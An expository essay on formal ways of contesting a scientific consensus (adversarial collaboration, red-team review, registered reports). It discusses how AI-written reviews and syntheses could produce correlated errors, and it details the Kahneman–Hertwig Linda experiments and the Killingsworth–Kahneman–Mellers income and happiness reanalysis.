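# Adversarial Collaboration, Red-Team Review and Registered Reports as Ways to Contest a Scientific Consensus, Including One Produced by AI

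## Why science formalises disagreement, and what an AI-produced consensus would be

A scientific consensus is a conclusion that most specialists in a field accept and build on without testing it again. Fields could not advance without such conclusions, because nobody has time to recheck everything, but some turn out to be wrong, and doubters need a way to reopen the question. This usually happens informally, with a critic publishing an argument, the other side answering, and readers drawing their own conclusions. Over the last few decades, researchers have also built formal procedures in which the parties settle the rules before they argue. These procedures are also relevant to AI systems, which now do part of the reading, experimenting and reviewing from which a consensus grows. Someone may one day have to contest a conclusion that rests mainly on their work.

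### How scientists ordinarily disagree

Criticism begins before publication, with peer review. An author submits a manuscript to a journal (or, in computer science, to a conference), an editor sends it to a few independent experts, and their reports guide the editor's decision to accept it, reject it or ask for changes. Reviewers almost always work for free (Verma, 2026, *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*), and graduate students, postdoctoral researchers and junior professors do much of the reviewing.

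The results of peer review are uneven. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) cites a 2021 experiment at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, in which a paper's acceptance depended heavily on which reviewers it drew. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes another conference experiment, in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw that the organisers had inserted. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) lists further faults, including resistance to heterodox findings. This resistance matters most to anyone contesting a consensus, because the experts an editor is likely to choose mostly accept that consensus.

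Journals handle disagreement after publication through comment and reply. A critic sends the journal a letter or a longer commentary, the editor decides whether to print it, and the original authors usually get space to answer. In *Post-publication critique at top-ranked journals across scientific disciplines*, Hardwicke, Thibault and colleagues (2022) examined 330 leading journals, 15 in each of 22 disciplines, and found that 207 (63%) accepted critiques of their own articles. Where journals set limits, the median was 1,000 words and 12 weeks from publication. *The Lancet* gave letter-writers 250 words and two weeks; the *New England Journal of Medicine* gave them 175 words and three weeks. The statistician Douglas Altman had already objected to such deadlines in *Unjustified Restrictions on Letters to the Editor* (2005), complaining of a "statute of limitations" that protected authors from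 criticism of their methods after a short period.

Hardwicke and colleagues then sampled 2,066 research articles published in 2018 in the journals that did accept critiques. Only 39 articles (1.9%) had a linked critique, and there were 58 critiques in all. Authors replied to 44 of these, and in 41 replies they maintained that their core claims stood. Two critiques led to a correction. Some of the 41 replies were presumably right, but the study did not try to judge them. It also left out criticism inside other research articles, on social media or on PubPeer, a website for comments on published papers. Scientists therefore certainly criticise published work more often than the study counted, but the criticism seldom appears with the original article.

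### Three weaknesses

Each side in a scientific dispute usually designs its own tests. The psychologist and Nobel laureate Daniel Kahneman grew frustrated with debates in which scholars talked past each other and cited only the evidence that suited them, according to Parker (2024), in *Bioethics and the value of disagreement*. Confirmation bias, the tendency to look for, interpret and remember evidence in ways that favour what one already believes, is enough to cause this even when everyone is honest. A researcher who believes a theory will tend to pick the task, measure and population on which it does well, and will look harder for mistakes when a result contradicts it. Two camps can continue this way for decades, each accumulating supportive experiments that the other does not regard as fair.

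Another weakness is journals' preference for positive results. *The replication crisis has led to positive structural, procedural, and community changes* (Korbmacher, Azevedo and colleagues, 2023) describes how editors and reviewers have favoured novel findings that support a hypothesis, and how many journals have resisted null results and replications (repeats of earlier studies). A null result is a finding in which the predicted effect did not show up, either because the effect does not exist or because the study was too small or too crude to detect it. The unpublished work stays in what researchers call the file drawer, so the literature comes to overstate the evidence for an effect, a distortion known as publication bias. This bias hurts challengers more than defenders, because someone who doubts an established effect will often try to reproduce it and fail, and journals have been reluctant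 to publish such failures.

Preregistration, a dated public record of hypotheses, methods and analyses made before the researchers see the data, partly remedies both problems. Hardwicke and colleagues used it themselves. They registered their plan in February 2020, and when they later added another measure of how common critiques are, the share of sampled articles that were themselves critiques (5.6%), they labelled it as not preregistered. Readers can therefore tell which measures the team planned and which it added later. But preregistration cannot make a one-sided test fair, because a researcher may register in good faith an experiment that the rival camp would have rejected immediately. Nor does registration alone give journals a reason to publish a null result.

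Finally, careful criticism earns the critic little credit. Checking a paper properly may mean obtaining its data, repeating its analysis and perhaps running a new experiment, yet the usual reward is a letter. The letters in the sample had a median length of about 250 words. Of the 58 critiques, 51 contained no new data or analysis, which is unsurprising because the criticised article stated that its data were available in only three cases and offered them on request in five more. Attempts to host criticism elsewhere have also struggled. PubMed Commons, a commenting service for biomedical papers, closed in 2018 because few people used it.

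### Structured dissent

Structured dissent is disagreement that follows an agreed procedure with roles, rules and a recorded outcome. Its three best-documented formats differ in what they fix in advance.

- An adversarial collaboration fixes the test: holders of rival views agree beforehand on a study that could tell their views apart, and publish the result together.
- A red-team review fixes the critics: somebody recruits people, and often pays them, to find the faults in a study.
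- A registered report fixes the decision to publish: a journal reviews the question and the methods, and accepts the article in principle before any results exist.

Each format addresses one of the weaknesses above more directly than the other two do. Adversarial collaboration addresses the problem of rivals designing their own tests. Parker breaks it into four steps: the parties identify exactly where they disagree, agree on what evidence would resolve the matter, gather that evidence together, and publish the results jointly, whichever side they favour. Red-team review changes what a critic stands to gain. Registered reports address the file-drawer problem, because the journal commits to publishing before anyone knows whether the result is null.

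These procedures often need an arbiter, a neutral party who settles disputes over the design or judges criticisms. Rivals who agree in principle to a joint test can still disagree over the wording of a question or the exclusion of a participant, and a critic and an author seldom agree without help on how serious an error is.

### What an AI-produced consensus would be

An AI-produced consensus is a conclusion that people treat as settled because AI systems did most of the research, synthesis or review behind it. The word "most" matters because scientists now often use AI in work whose conclusions are still their own. *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance* (2026) estimates that 54% of astronomy papers in 2025, and 87% in the first half of 2026, show traces of a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.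 That estimate includes papers in which a model only fixed the grammar of one section. Astronomers who use AI this way still choose the questions and make the measurements, so any consensus they reach is not AI-produced.

An AI-produced consensus needs separate attention because of correlated errors, which are mistakes that several reviewers or models share, so that their agreement adds little evidence. Suppose that each of three reviewers has an even chance of missing a particular flaw. If they err independently, all three will miss it one time in eight. If they all rely on one model with one blind spot, all three will miss it half the time, and their three approvals provide no more evidence than one. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) collects earlier findings that systems built on the same model make correlated errors, and a warning that AI tools may give scientists "illusions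 of understanding" by narrowing the theories and methods they explore. In the paper's own test, coding agents used varied methods and still reached consistent results, but interpretation was their weak point. Consistent results from varied methods ordinarily persuade scientists, so a shared error of interpretation would be hard to see from outside.

Such a consensus could come about in three ways, which may combine.

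**AI systems write the syntheses.** Most doctors and officials rely on systematic reviews, which gather and summarise all the relevant studies by a stated method, rather than reading the primary studies themselves. Zabaleta and Lin (2026), in *PRISMA-LLM*, analysed 888 papers on automating such reviews and found that automation has moved beyond literature searches into deciding which studies to include and extracting their data, stages at which an error changes the evidence itself. Among 118 papers whose overall verdict on a language model was purely positive, 52% still reported that it fell short of the reliability or performance the task required. The analysis covers what researchers are trying out and doesn't count the published reviews that AI systems wrote. Al Kalbani (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, tested AI tools against a review compiled by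 hand from 102 articles about a weather pattern, and advises researchers to check each claim such a tool writes before building their own text on it.

"Bixonimania", an apparently fabricated disease, is a small example of how a falsehood can spread this way. It first appeared in preprints (papers posted without peer review) under the name of a researcher who does not exist. According to *Quo Vadis?* (2026), ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Perplexity all repeated the claim, and so did human researchers who relied on AI output.

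Several systems, which their developers call AI scientists, can now propose an idea, run computational experiments and write the paper. Emami, Willard and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, surveyed these systems and found that most leave people to set the goal and check the result. A small amount of the output has faced outside judgement. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) records that three manuscripts from one system, AI Scientist-v2, entered double-blind review, in which authors and reviewers do not know each other's names. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) reports that The AI Scientist's developers think it lacks the strategic judgement to tell which research directions are worth pursuing. Human scientists also use AI, already on a large scale. Emami and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which AI-augmented research yielded three times as many papers,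 with topics 5% less diverse.

**AI systems review the papers.** This has gone furthest, at least in computer science. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that each of the 22,977 papers in full review at the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) received one clearly labelled AI review. The AI reviews gave no score or recommendation and did not replace any human reviewer. Of the committee members who answered a survey, 13.8% reported that the AI review had changed their evaluation of a paper.

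Unofficial use is harder to measure. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) divided its 2026 reviewers between a ban on language models and a policy that allowed them only for understanding papers and polishing text. Kim and colleagues ran a sample of the reviews through Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text, which classed 52.2% as human-written for papers under the ban and 37.0% for papers under the looser policy. Yet in an anonymous survey, only 22.5% of the reviewers under the ban admitted to using a model. Detectors often mistake polished human prose for machine prose, and the survey covered only reviewers who chose to answer. For another conference, ICLR 2026, *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026) cites Pangram's estimate, which has not been peer reviewed, that AI systems wrote about 21% of the official reviews in full.

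Outside computer science, the evidence is limited to surveys and anecdotes. TecnoAndroid's *Peer review e intelligenza artificiale*, an Italian news article, reports a survey by the publisher Frontiers of about 1,600 researchers, more than half of whom used AI when reviewing papers. It also describes two Italian researchers who received two identical reviews of one manuscript and concluded that both reviewers had used the same AI system. The editor discarded both reviews. If the wording had differed slightly, they would have passed for independent opinions. King and Worthington find that AI reviews now beat those of well-paid experts, but better reviews would not remove this difficulty.

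A field-wide AI-produced consensus is still mostly a prospect. AI systems assist with syntheses, run a small number of studies from start to finish, and write an uncertain but substantial share of reviews in one discipline, but people still choose most questions and make nearly all publication decisions. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) describes a path to such a consensus in which systems produce incorrect results quickly, reviewers check them imperfectly, and later work treats them as knowledge, while the many groups that consult the same models grow more alike in their methods.

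### What a formal contest must deliver

Whoever produced a consensus, a procedure for contesting it has to supply four things, and comment and reply often fails to supply them.

Someone must have the right to object. The Committee on Publication Ethics, which sets standards for journals, requires its members to allow debate after publication. In the study by Hardwicke and colleagues, 123 journals offered no route for critiques, and 83 of those were members. The right to object also has to last, because a critic may find the decisive error years after a four-week window for critiques has closed.

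Both sides must accept a test before they know its result, because otherwise the loser can always claim afterwards that it was unfair. Even if AI systems did most of the work behind a conclusion, a person or institution must still accept the test as the conclusion's defender, or nobody is bound by the result.

The contest needs a judge with no stake in the answer. Journals sometimes ask the criticised authors to assess a critique. Hardwicke and colleagues note that these authors may give useful feedback but are not neutral, and suggest that journals appoint an independent editor for critiques and publish how many critiques they receive and reject. An AI judge would also need to be independent of the model whose errors may be at issue.

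The outcome must also change the published record, through a correction, a retraction, a revised synthesis, or at least a permanent notice beside the original article. Otherwise, someone who reads the article may never learn that it was overturned.

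## The Linda problem: Kahneman and Hertwig design a test together

In the late 1990s Kahneman and the psychologist Ralph Hertwig disagreed about what a well-known experiment had measured. They decided to test the question together rather than exchange critiques. *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001) reports the three experiments that followed, which concern a fictitious woman called Linda. Barbara Mellers, then at Ohio State University, was the arbiter.

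### The conjunction effect

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described a woman named Linda to 142 undergraduates. She is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, and as a student she cared deeply about discrimination and social justice and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. Tversky and Kahneman asked whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement, and 85% of the students picked the second answer.

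That answer is wrong whatever Linda is like, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. If 10 of 100 women like Linda are bank tellers, then at most 10 are feminist bank tellers. Under the conjunction rule, two things together can't be more probable than either one alone, so P(A and B) ≤ P(B), whether or not A and B are related. The conjunction effect is people's tendency to judge the combination more probable than its less likely part.

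Tversky and Kahneman blamed a mental shortcut, the representativeness heuristic. When people are asked for a probability, they instead judge how well Linda matches a stereotype, and adding feminism improves the match even though it shrinks the group. Tversky and Kahneman had another 88 students rank eight descriptions, including these two, by how closely Linda resembled the typical member of each group. Their average ranking was almost the same as the average ranking by probability from different students (a correlation of 0.98).

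They also tried several ways to make the effect go away. When 119 students rated each statement separately on a nine-point scale, 82% still rated the combination higher. The figure fell to 57% when the plain statement was changed to "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", and to 56% when students were asked which statement they would bet on to win $10. The only group in which a minority made the error, 36%, was 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses.

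### Hertwig's two claims

Hertwig's first claim was that the effect disappears when people estimate frequencies instead of probabilities. Gerd Gigerenzer, his teacher and the best-known critic of Kahneman's work, had argued that people reason better about counts ("of 100 people like Linda, how many are bank tellers?") than about the probability of a single event. Tversky and Kahneman had themselves found in 1983 that counts greatly weakened the effect in a question about age and health. Hertwig and Gigerenzer later asked participants about 200 women like Linda, and the effect vanished.

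Kahneman and Tversky replied in 1996 that this happened only because each participant had estimated both groups, which made it easy to see that one included the other. When they had different students estimate each group, the average estimate was higher for "bank tellers and active feminists" than for "bank tellers".

Hertwig's second claim was about the word "and", which in probability theory means the overlap of two groups (their intersection) but in ordinary English often means everyone in either group (their union), as in "we invited friends and colleagues". A participant who reads "bank tellers and active feminists" as a union will rightly give a larger number than for bank tellers alone. In 1997 Hertwig tested this on students in Munich, with 30 in each group. Out of 1,000 women like Linda, students estimated an average of 132 when asked about bank tellers and 337 when asked about "bank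 tellers and active feminists". When Hertwig replaced "and active feminists" with "who are active in the feminist movement", the average fell to 125. Of the students who judged the "and" phrase, 30% had asked, unprompted, which meaning the experimenter intended.

### The agreed predictions

Kahneman conceded that "and" can be ambiguous, but didn't believe his participants had read it as a union. He agreed with Hertwig that "who are" would remove the effect, because he thought the phrase pushed people towards the overlap. Testing "who are" therefore could not show which of them was right. Hertwig proposed "bank tellers and are feminists", which is clumsy English but hard to read as a union, and predicted no effect. Kahneman accepted the phrase and predicted an effect. He also added "feminist bank tellers", which has no "and", and predicted an effect there too.

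Mellers collected the data, and the parties agreed that each side could propose one further experiment after the first. In all three experiments, each participant read about Linda and about James, who came from a bohemian family, had dropped out of college and had travelled to Asia to learn crafts. Participants then estimated how many of 100 people like Linda or James fitted a description. For Linda, the likely description was "feminists" and the unlikely one was "bank tellers"; for James, they were "artists" and "Republicans".

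Different groups judged different descriptions. The researchers counted a conjunction effect when the average estimate for a combined phrase was significantly higher than the average for the unlikely description. Because no participant judged both, the study can compare only group averages and gives no error rate to compare with the 85% reported in 1983.

### Three experiments

Experiment 1 averaged 108 Ohio State students per group. Each student also estimated one filler item that was not under test, "high school teachers" for Linda and "unemployed" for James. For Linda, the effect appeared with "and", "and are", "who are" and "feminist bank tellers". Kahneman was right about "and are", and both men were wrong about "who are". For James, no phrase produced the effect.

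The authors suspected that the filler items had caused the difference between Linda and James, so Hertwig proposed an Experiment 2 without them (an average of 96 students per group, each paid $1). The effect remained with "and" but vanished with "and are" and "who are", as Hertwig had originally predicted. Kahneman then proposed Experiment 3, in which about 40 Berkeley students per group ranked the target among five filler items before giving their estimates. The effect returned with both "and" and "and are".

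The table gives the average estimates, out of 100, that Mellers and colleagues report. A dagger marks a combined phrase that scored significantly above the unlikely description.

| Description | Experiment 1 (one filler) | Experiment 2 (no filler) | Experiment 3 (five fillers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linda: feminists | 58.1 | 47.7 | 47.9 |
| Linda: bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 |
| Linda: "and" | 39.9† | 30.4† | 26.4† |
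| Linda: "and are" | 40.2† | 21.8 | 22.8† |
| Linda: "who are" | 34.6† | 23.1 | not tested |
| James: artists | 41.0 | 45.1 | 47.1 |
| James: Republicans | 28.9 | 19.8 | 12.7 |
| James: "and" | 33.1 | 42.7† | 22.9† |
| James: "and are" | 32.0 | 20.0 | 21.4† |
| James: "who are" | 26.5 | 24.0 | not tested |

Frequency formats alone did not remove the effect. Removing the filler items did, but only with Hertwig's phrases. The averages also limit how much a misreading of "and" can explain. If every participant had read it as a union, the average estimate for "bank tellers and feminists" should have been at least as high as the one for feminists alone. It was far lower in all three experiments, so at most some participants read it that way. The two averages were close only for James in Experiment 2, at 42.7 for "Republicans and artists" and 45.1 for artists.

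### One set of results, two explanations

Kahneman and Hertwig agreed that a filler item invites comparison. Many participants made their two estimates add up to 100 without being asked to, and the conjunction effect was more common among them. The two researchers disagreed about how the comparison affects people's thinking.

Kahneman held that Experiments 1 and 3 had conclusively ruled out the ambiguity explanation, because "and are" gave the same results as "and". Experiment 2 completely surprised him. He suggested that comparing Linda with a filler item encourages people to think in stereotypes, whereas a single question leads them to read the wording closely enough to notice that "and are" narrows the group. He admitted that he came up with this explanation after seeing the data, and he named results that would support or undermine it. For example, mild mental distraction should bring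 the effect back in Experiment 2, and having participants read the items aloud should weaken it in Experiment 1.

Hertwig agreed that ambiguity had mattered less in Experiments 1 and 3, but thought it explained Experiment 2 well. He was more suspicious of the design, arguing that a researcher could make the effect appear or disappear through the choice of filler items. The effect returned in Experiment 3 because the estimate for bank tellers fell from 21.4 to 14.3, while the estimate for "and are" hardly changed. He also warned against drawing conclusions about a logical rule from groups that never see both halves of the comparison, and quoted a 1990 paper, co-written by Mellers, that made the same point.

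Hertwig's suspicion has some merit, and the comparison between experiments has another weakness. Experiment 3 changed the number of filler items, added a ranking task and used students from another university, all at the same time, so the authors could not tell which change had brought the effect back.

Neither man gave up his theory, but each conceded a point in print. Hertwig acknowledged that ambiguity was only one cause of the effect, and Kahneman acknowledged that some conditions override the representativeness heuristic. They ended up agreeing on a set of facts but not on how to explain them. This was still progress since 1997, when they could not agree on whether the earlier experiments had measured an error at all.

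### The protocol

The paper ends with eight recommendations, based on a protocol Kahneman had drafted earlier and on what had gone wrong in the project.

1. A researcher who wants to attack a recent paper should first consider proposing a joint study. If the theories or laboratory habits differ greatly, a trusted colleague should act as arbiter, coordinating the work and collecting the data.
2. The parties agree on a first study that tests their claims against each other. Each says which results would at least partly change their mind and how they would interpret unwelcome ones, and the arbiter writes this down.
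3. If they dispute unpublished data, the first study includes a replication that both accept.
4. Everyone accepts beforehand that the first study will be inconclusive. Each side may then propose one more experiment, which the parties plan together.
5. All of them sign the resulting article. The arbiter can write the introduction, the results and the agreed conclusions. If serious disagreement remains, each side adds its own discussion, within a length set beforehand.
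6. The arbiter controls the data and may publish with one side if the other refuses to cooperate, provided that the article reports this.
7. The parties work quickly and to agreed deadlines, because delay breeds discord.
8. The arbiter has the casting vote on where to publish, and warns editors that demands for major revisions may be impossible to meet.

Most of the rules guard against a particular kind of failure. Without rule 6, for example, the side that did badly could block publication by refusing to sign. Under rule 8, editors would give up some of their usual control, presumably because a revision that satisfies one adversary may be unacceptable to the other.

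Rules 2 and 4 go back to an experience that Kahneman described two decades later in *Adversarial Collaboration*, a lecture for the website Edge. He said that he and his wife, the psychologist Anne Treisman, had once run a series of experiments to settle a disagreement about attention. Treisman would agree beforehand that a certain result would contradict her theory, but within minutes of seeing that result she would find a convincing reason why it did not. When she designed a test of his view, he did the same. He called this the "15 IQ point benefit", meaning that people can explain a surprising result they could not have predicted. A written record of predictions shows which explanations came only after the results, and a second experiment gives each side a chance to test them.

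In the same lecture Kahneman explained why he disliked the usual sequence of critique, reply and rejoinder, which he called "angry science". He complained that critics caricature an opponent's position, refute its weakest argument and declare the whole position destroyed, and that hardly anyone concedes a point. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Inside the Psychologist’s Studio*, he said that onlookers keep score "like a boxing match" and learn very little. He recalled that the work with Hertwig took a long time and was sometimes disagreeable, because both of them wanted to win and neither entirely trusted the other, but they got on well afterwards.

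### The precedent of 1988

Mellers and colleagues presented adversarial collaboration as a new method but had to withdraw the claim within months. The journal's *Erratum* (2001) records that the psychologist Edwin Locke had told them the method, "though good, is not new", and that they apologised to him, Gary Latham and Miriam Erez for missing the paper those three published in 1988.

Erez's experiments had suggested that workers commit to a goal more firmly, and perform better, if they help to set it, while Latham's had suggested that taking part made little difference. According to *It Was Science at Its Best*, a column from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology, the two reviewed each other's studies and then, with Locke as mediator, listed the differences that might explain the conflict. Some of these had never been published. For example, Latham's experimenters gave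 their instructions in a friendly, supportive way and told people that the goal was difficult but attainable, whereas Erez's simply told them what score to reach. Erez had also worked in Israel and used group discussions.

Each of them then designed two experiments, and research assistants ran all four. The results brought them closer to agreement than Kahneman and Hertwig would come. Both accepted that a goal a manager assigns and explains works as well as one that workers help set. Most of the other differences in procedure had little effect, or changed commitment but not performance. The article also disclosed mistakes the experimenters had made, and each of the three wrote a separate commentary, as the 2001 protocol would later recommend. It may have helped that Latham and Erez began by asking why their past results differed, because it is easier to concede a difference in procedure than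 to give up a theory of how people think.

### The 2021 replication

Twenty years after the Linda collaboration, Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021) repeated its test with 1,032 people recruited online, in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*. They preregistered the study and assigned about 250 people to each of four descriptions: the likely one, the unlikely one, the two joined by "and", and the two joined by "and are". They left out filler items because these lead people to answer by comparing items, so their design most resembled Experiment 2, in which "and are" had removed the conjunction effect.

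This time there was no sign that "and are" lowered the estimates. For Linda, the average estimate was 9.9 for bank tellers, 18.8 for the "and" phrase and 19.6 for the "and are" phrase. Both phrases scored about half a standard deviation above bank tellers, a moderate difference. The team also calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how probable the data are under two hypotheses. The data were about 13 times more probable if the two phrases were equivalent than if "and" had inflated the estimates, as Hertwig's claim implied it would.

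James showed no effect. Estimates for Republicans averaged 18.4, slightly above those for "and" (15.2) and "and are" (15.6). The replicators point out that James was a weaker stereotype: participants thought that 36 of 100 people like him were artists, whereas 58 of 100 women like Linda were feminists. Mellers and colleagues had given much the same reason for the James item's failure in Experiment 1. This explanation fits Kahneman's theory, but it also means that the effect depends on choosing a suitable character.

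The replication favours Kahneman on the original question, at least for Linda. It also removes support for both explanations written in 2001, since each tried to explain why the effect disappeared in Experiment 2. Differences between students and online participants might explain the change, but the newer study had more than twice as many people per group. The adversaries had agreed that Experiment 2 was a fair test and had accepted its result, but that did not make the result reliable, because the groups had fewer than 100 people each.

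## How later adversarial collaborations in psychology ended

Two decades after the Linda experiments, Kahneman entered another adversarial collaboration, again with Mellers as arbiter. The question was whether people feel happier the more they earn. Small groups had been a weakness of the Linda study, but this time each side had already published a study with at least hundreds of thousands of responses.

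### A plateau at $75,000, and a study without one

Kahneman and Deaton (2010), in *High income improves evaluation of life but not emotional well-being*, analysed more than 450,000 responses to a Gallup survey of US residents from 2008 and 2009. The survey measured life evaluation, or how people rate their lives when they think about them, on a ladder from 0 to 10. It measured emotional well-being, or how people feel from day to day, with yes-or-no questions about the previous day, such as whether they had felt a lot of happiness, worry or sadness. Life evaluation rose with income across the whole income range, but emotional well-being stopped rising at about $75,000 a year.

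The $75,000 figure is approximate because Gallup recorded income in bands. People in the $90,000 to $120,000 band reported positive feelings slightly more often than people in the $60,000 to $90,000 band, and the gap of 0.8 percentage points was clearly larger than chance. People earning over $120,000 reported them no more often than those in the $90,000 to $120,000 band. If everyone in the $90,000 to $120,000 band was already on the plateau, the plateau must begin at $90,000 or lower, and $75,000 is the midpoint of the band below.

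Matthew Killingsworth, a researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, doubted that yes-or-no questions about yesterday could measure how people feel. For *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year* (Killingsworth, 2021), he used a smartphone app to ask people at random moments, "How do you feel right now?" They answered on a continuous scale from "Very bad" to "Very good". He collected 1,725,994 reports from 33,391 employed American adults. Like Kahneman and Deaton, he used the logarithm of income, so a rise from $30,000 to $60,000 counts the same as one from $100,000 to $200,000. Happiness rose in a straight line with log income, with a slope of 0.109 up to $80,000 and 0.110 above it.

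He suspected that the plateau was a ceiling effect, in which so many people give the highest possible answer that the scale cannot register further improvement. In the two earlier studies that had found a plateau, over 70% of responses from even the poorest group were at the maximum for positive feelings, compared with 5.5% of responses in his data. The weakness of his study was that its participants were not representative of Americans. He answered that their incomes closely matched the census, and that their life satisfaction rose with income as it does in representative surveys.

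### The joint reanalysis

*Income and emotional well-being* (Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers, 2023) began with concessions from both sides. Kahneman accepted that Killingsworth had the better measure and that average happiness rises steadily with log income. Killingsworth accepted that the flattening was real and that an adequate study should reproduce it. To explain how both patterns could exist in the same data, the collaborators hypothesized that an unhappy minority becomes less unhappy as income rises to a threshold and then stops improving, while everyone else continues to become happier even at high incomes.

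They tested this using only Killingsworth's existing data. They set the threshold by adjusting the 2010 upper limit of $90,000 for inflation, which gave $97,000. Killingsworth had recorded income in bands, and $97,000 fell in the band that ended at $100,000, so they divided the data there.

Their method was quantile regression. In effect, it ranks the people at each income level from least to most happy and follows one rank, such as the 15th percentile, from level to level. They fitted a separate straight line on each side of the threshold:

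- up to $100,000: happiness = a₁ + b₁ × log(income)
- above $100,000: happiness = a₂ + b₂ × log(income)

Flattening means b₁ is clearly positive and b₂ is close to zero. The table gives Killingsworth and colleagues' slopes for the less happy part of the sample. A dagger marks a slope that is not significantly different from zero at the 5% level.

| Percentile of happiness | Slope up to $100,000 (b₁) | Slope above $100,000 (b₂) |
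|---|---|---|
| 5th (least happy) | 2.34 | 0.25† |
| 10th | 1.75 | 0.52† |
| 15th | 1.90 | 0.34† |
| 20th | 1.84 | 0.62† |
| 25th | 1.52 | 1.12 |
| 30th | 1.33 | 1.21 |
| 35th | 1.26 | 1.21 |

The flattening appeared only among roughly the least happy 20%. At the median, happiness rose with income at about the same rate above and below $100,000. At the 85th percentile it rose faster above $100,000, which none of the three had expected. The evidence for this acceleration (P = 0.023) was much weaker than for the flattening at the 15th percentile (P = 0.0002). The slowdown among the unhappy and the acceleration among the happiest partly cancelled out, which helps explain why the average had looked like a straight line.

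All of these effects are small. Median happiness differed by about five points on a 100-point scale between people with household incomes of $15,000 and $250,000. In the 2010 data, a fourfold difference in income had less than a third of the effect of a headache.

The three then explained how each earlier study had gone wrong. Kahneman and Deaton had treated their questions as a measure of happiness, but most people gave the happiest possible answers, so the questions could distinguish only degrees of unhappiness. The three compared the questions to a test of mental functioning that most elderly patients pass easily, which can show how severe someone's dementia is but can't distinguish among healthy people. On the plateau reported in 2010, 11% of answers to the positive items and 19% of answers to the negative ones indicated unhappiness, close to the 15 to 20% of people for whom happiness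 flattened in Killingsworth's data. If Kahneman and Deaton had written that unhappiness stops falling at $75,000, they would have had no grounds for a claim about happy people.

Killingsworth's mistake was to examine only averages. They describe the data adequately if the whole distribution of happiness moves up together as income rises, but he had not checked whether it did. The article attributes both mistakes to standard practice in social science.

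Here both adversaries conceded more in print than Kahneman and Hertwig had, though their explanation also allowed each to have been partly right. The article notes that Deaton took no part and that readers should not assume he endorses its conclusions. Killingsworth analyzed the data himself, whereas the 2001 protocol would have put the arbiter in charge of the data, but he published figures for each participant, so outsiders could check the work.

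### What the adversaries had not questioned

Researchers outside the collaboration criticized the threshold. Arslan (2024), in *The miseries that remain may yet be alleviated*, pointed out that the collaborators had taken it from the 2010 study rather than estimating it from Killingsworth's data. Their model also allowed a₁ and a₂ to differ freely, so the two lines did not have to meet. At the 15th percentile they did not, which implied that unhappy people suddenly become happier at $100,000. The collaborators' article did not mention this implication.

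Ruben Arslan, a psychologist at Leipzig, reanalysed the data with a curve that could bend anywhere. The curve did not fit the data clearly better than a straight line, and any flattening came above $200,000, where there were few participants. When he made the two lines meet at $100,000, the slope did not change significantly at any of the percentiles discussed.

The economist Mikkel Bennedsen reached a different conclusion from the same data. In *Income and emotional well-being* (2024), he kept the two-line model but searched for the threshold that minimized the sum of squared differences between the model and the data. It lay between $175,000 and $250,000. With a threshold of $200,000, happiness was flat above it at every percentile he examined, including the happiest. This would restore the plateau for everyone, at a much higher income. But about 9% of the participants, roughly 3,000 people,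 earned $200,000 or more, and a relationship this weak is hard to detect in a group of that size.

Rohrer and Wenz (2024), in *Inappropriate causal assumptions underlie Killingsworth, Kahneman, and Mellers’ conclusions*, objected to how the collaborators interpreted the percentiles. The collaborators wrote that the suffering "of the unhappy group" diminishes as income rises to $100,000 and hardly at all beyond that. But the people at the 15th percentile of happiness among those earning $50,000 are not the same people as those at the 15th percentile among those earning $200,000. Treating them as one group assumes that a change in income leaves people's happiness ranking largely unchanged. Rohrer and Wenz find this implausible, because money solves some people's problems better than others'. The analysis also did not account for other differences between rich and poor, such as age or health.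 The collaborators said they were only describing associations, but Rohrer and Wenz doubt that this disclaimer helps when the article opens by asking whether larger incomes make people happier.

None of these critics disputes that the 2010 questions failed to tell happy people apart, so that part of the explanation looks secure. The claim that happiness levels off at $100,000 for the unhappiest fifth looks much less secure. The two adversaries had examined the assumptions they disagreed about, but both accepted the threshold, so neither had a reason to test it. A joint study can therefore miss mistakes that both sides share. Arslan's letter and the one by Rohrer and Wenz appeared 20 months after the joint article, through the ordinary comment process that adversarial collaboration is meant to improve on.

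### Three theories of working memory

Kahneman's collaborations each produced a single article, but a group of memory researchers worked together for several years. They study working memory, the small amount of information people keep in mind while they think or act, such as a phone number they are about to dial.

Robert Logie of the University of Edinburgh defends the multicomponent model of working memory, in which separate systems hold words, hold images and carry out mental operations. Nelson Cowan of the University of Missouri regards working memory as the active part of long-term memory, with no separate stores for words and images. Pierre Barrouillet and Valérie Camos, who work in Switzerland, argue that storing and processing information compete for a person's attention over time.

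The theories predict different results when people do two things at once. A typical experiment asks participants to memorise some letters, do arithmetic, and then recall the letters. The two tasks should interfere with each other if they share one limited resource, but only a little if separate systems handle them. An early experiment shows why this is hard to settle. Logie (2023), in *Strategies, debates, and adversarial collaboration in working memory*, describes how Alan Baddeley and Graham Hitch, the founders of the multicomponent model, found that people could hold three letters or digits in mind with no loss in either task, but that six impaired both. Baddeley and Hitch concluded that a small verbal store had overflowed and drawn on another component. A supporter of the shared-resource theory could reply that three letters are too light a load to reveal the competition.

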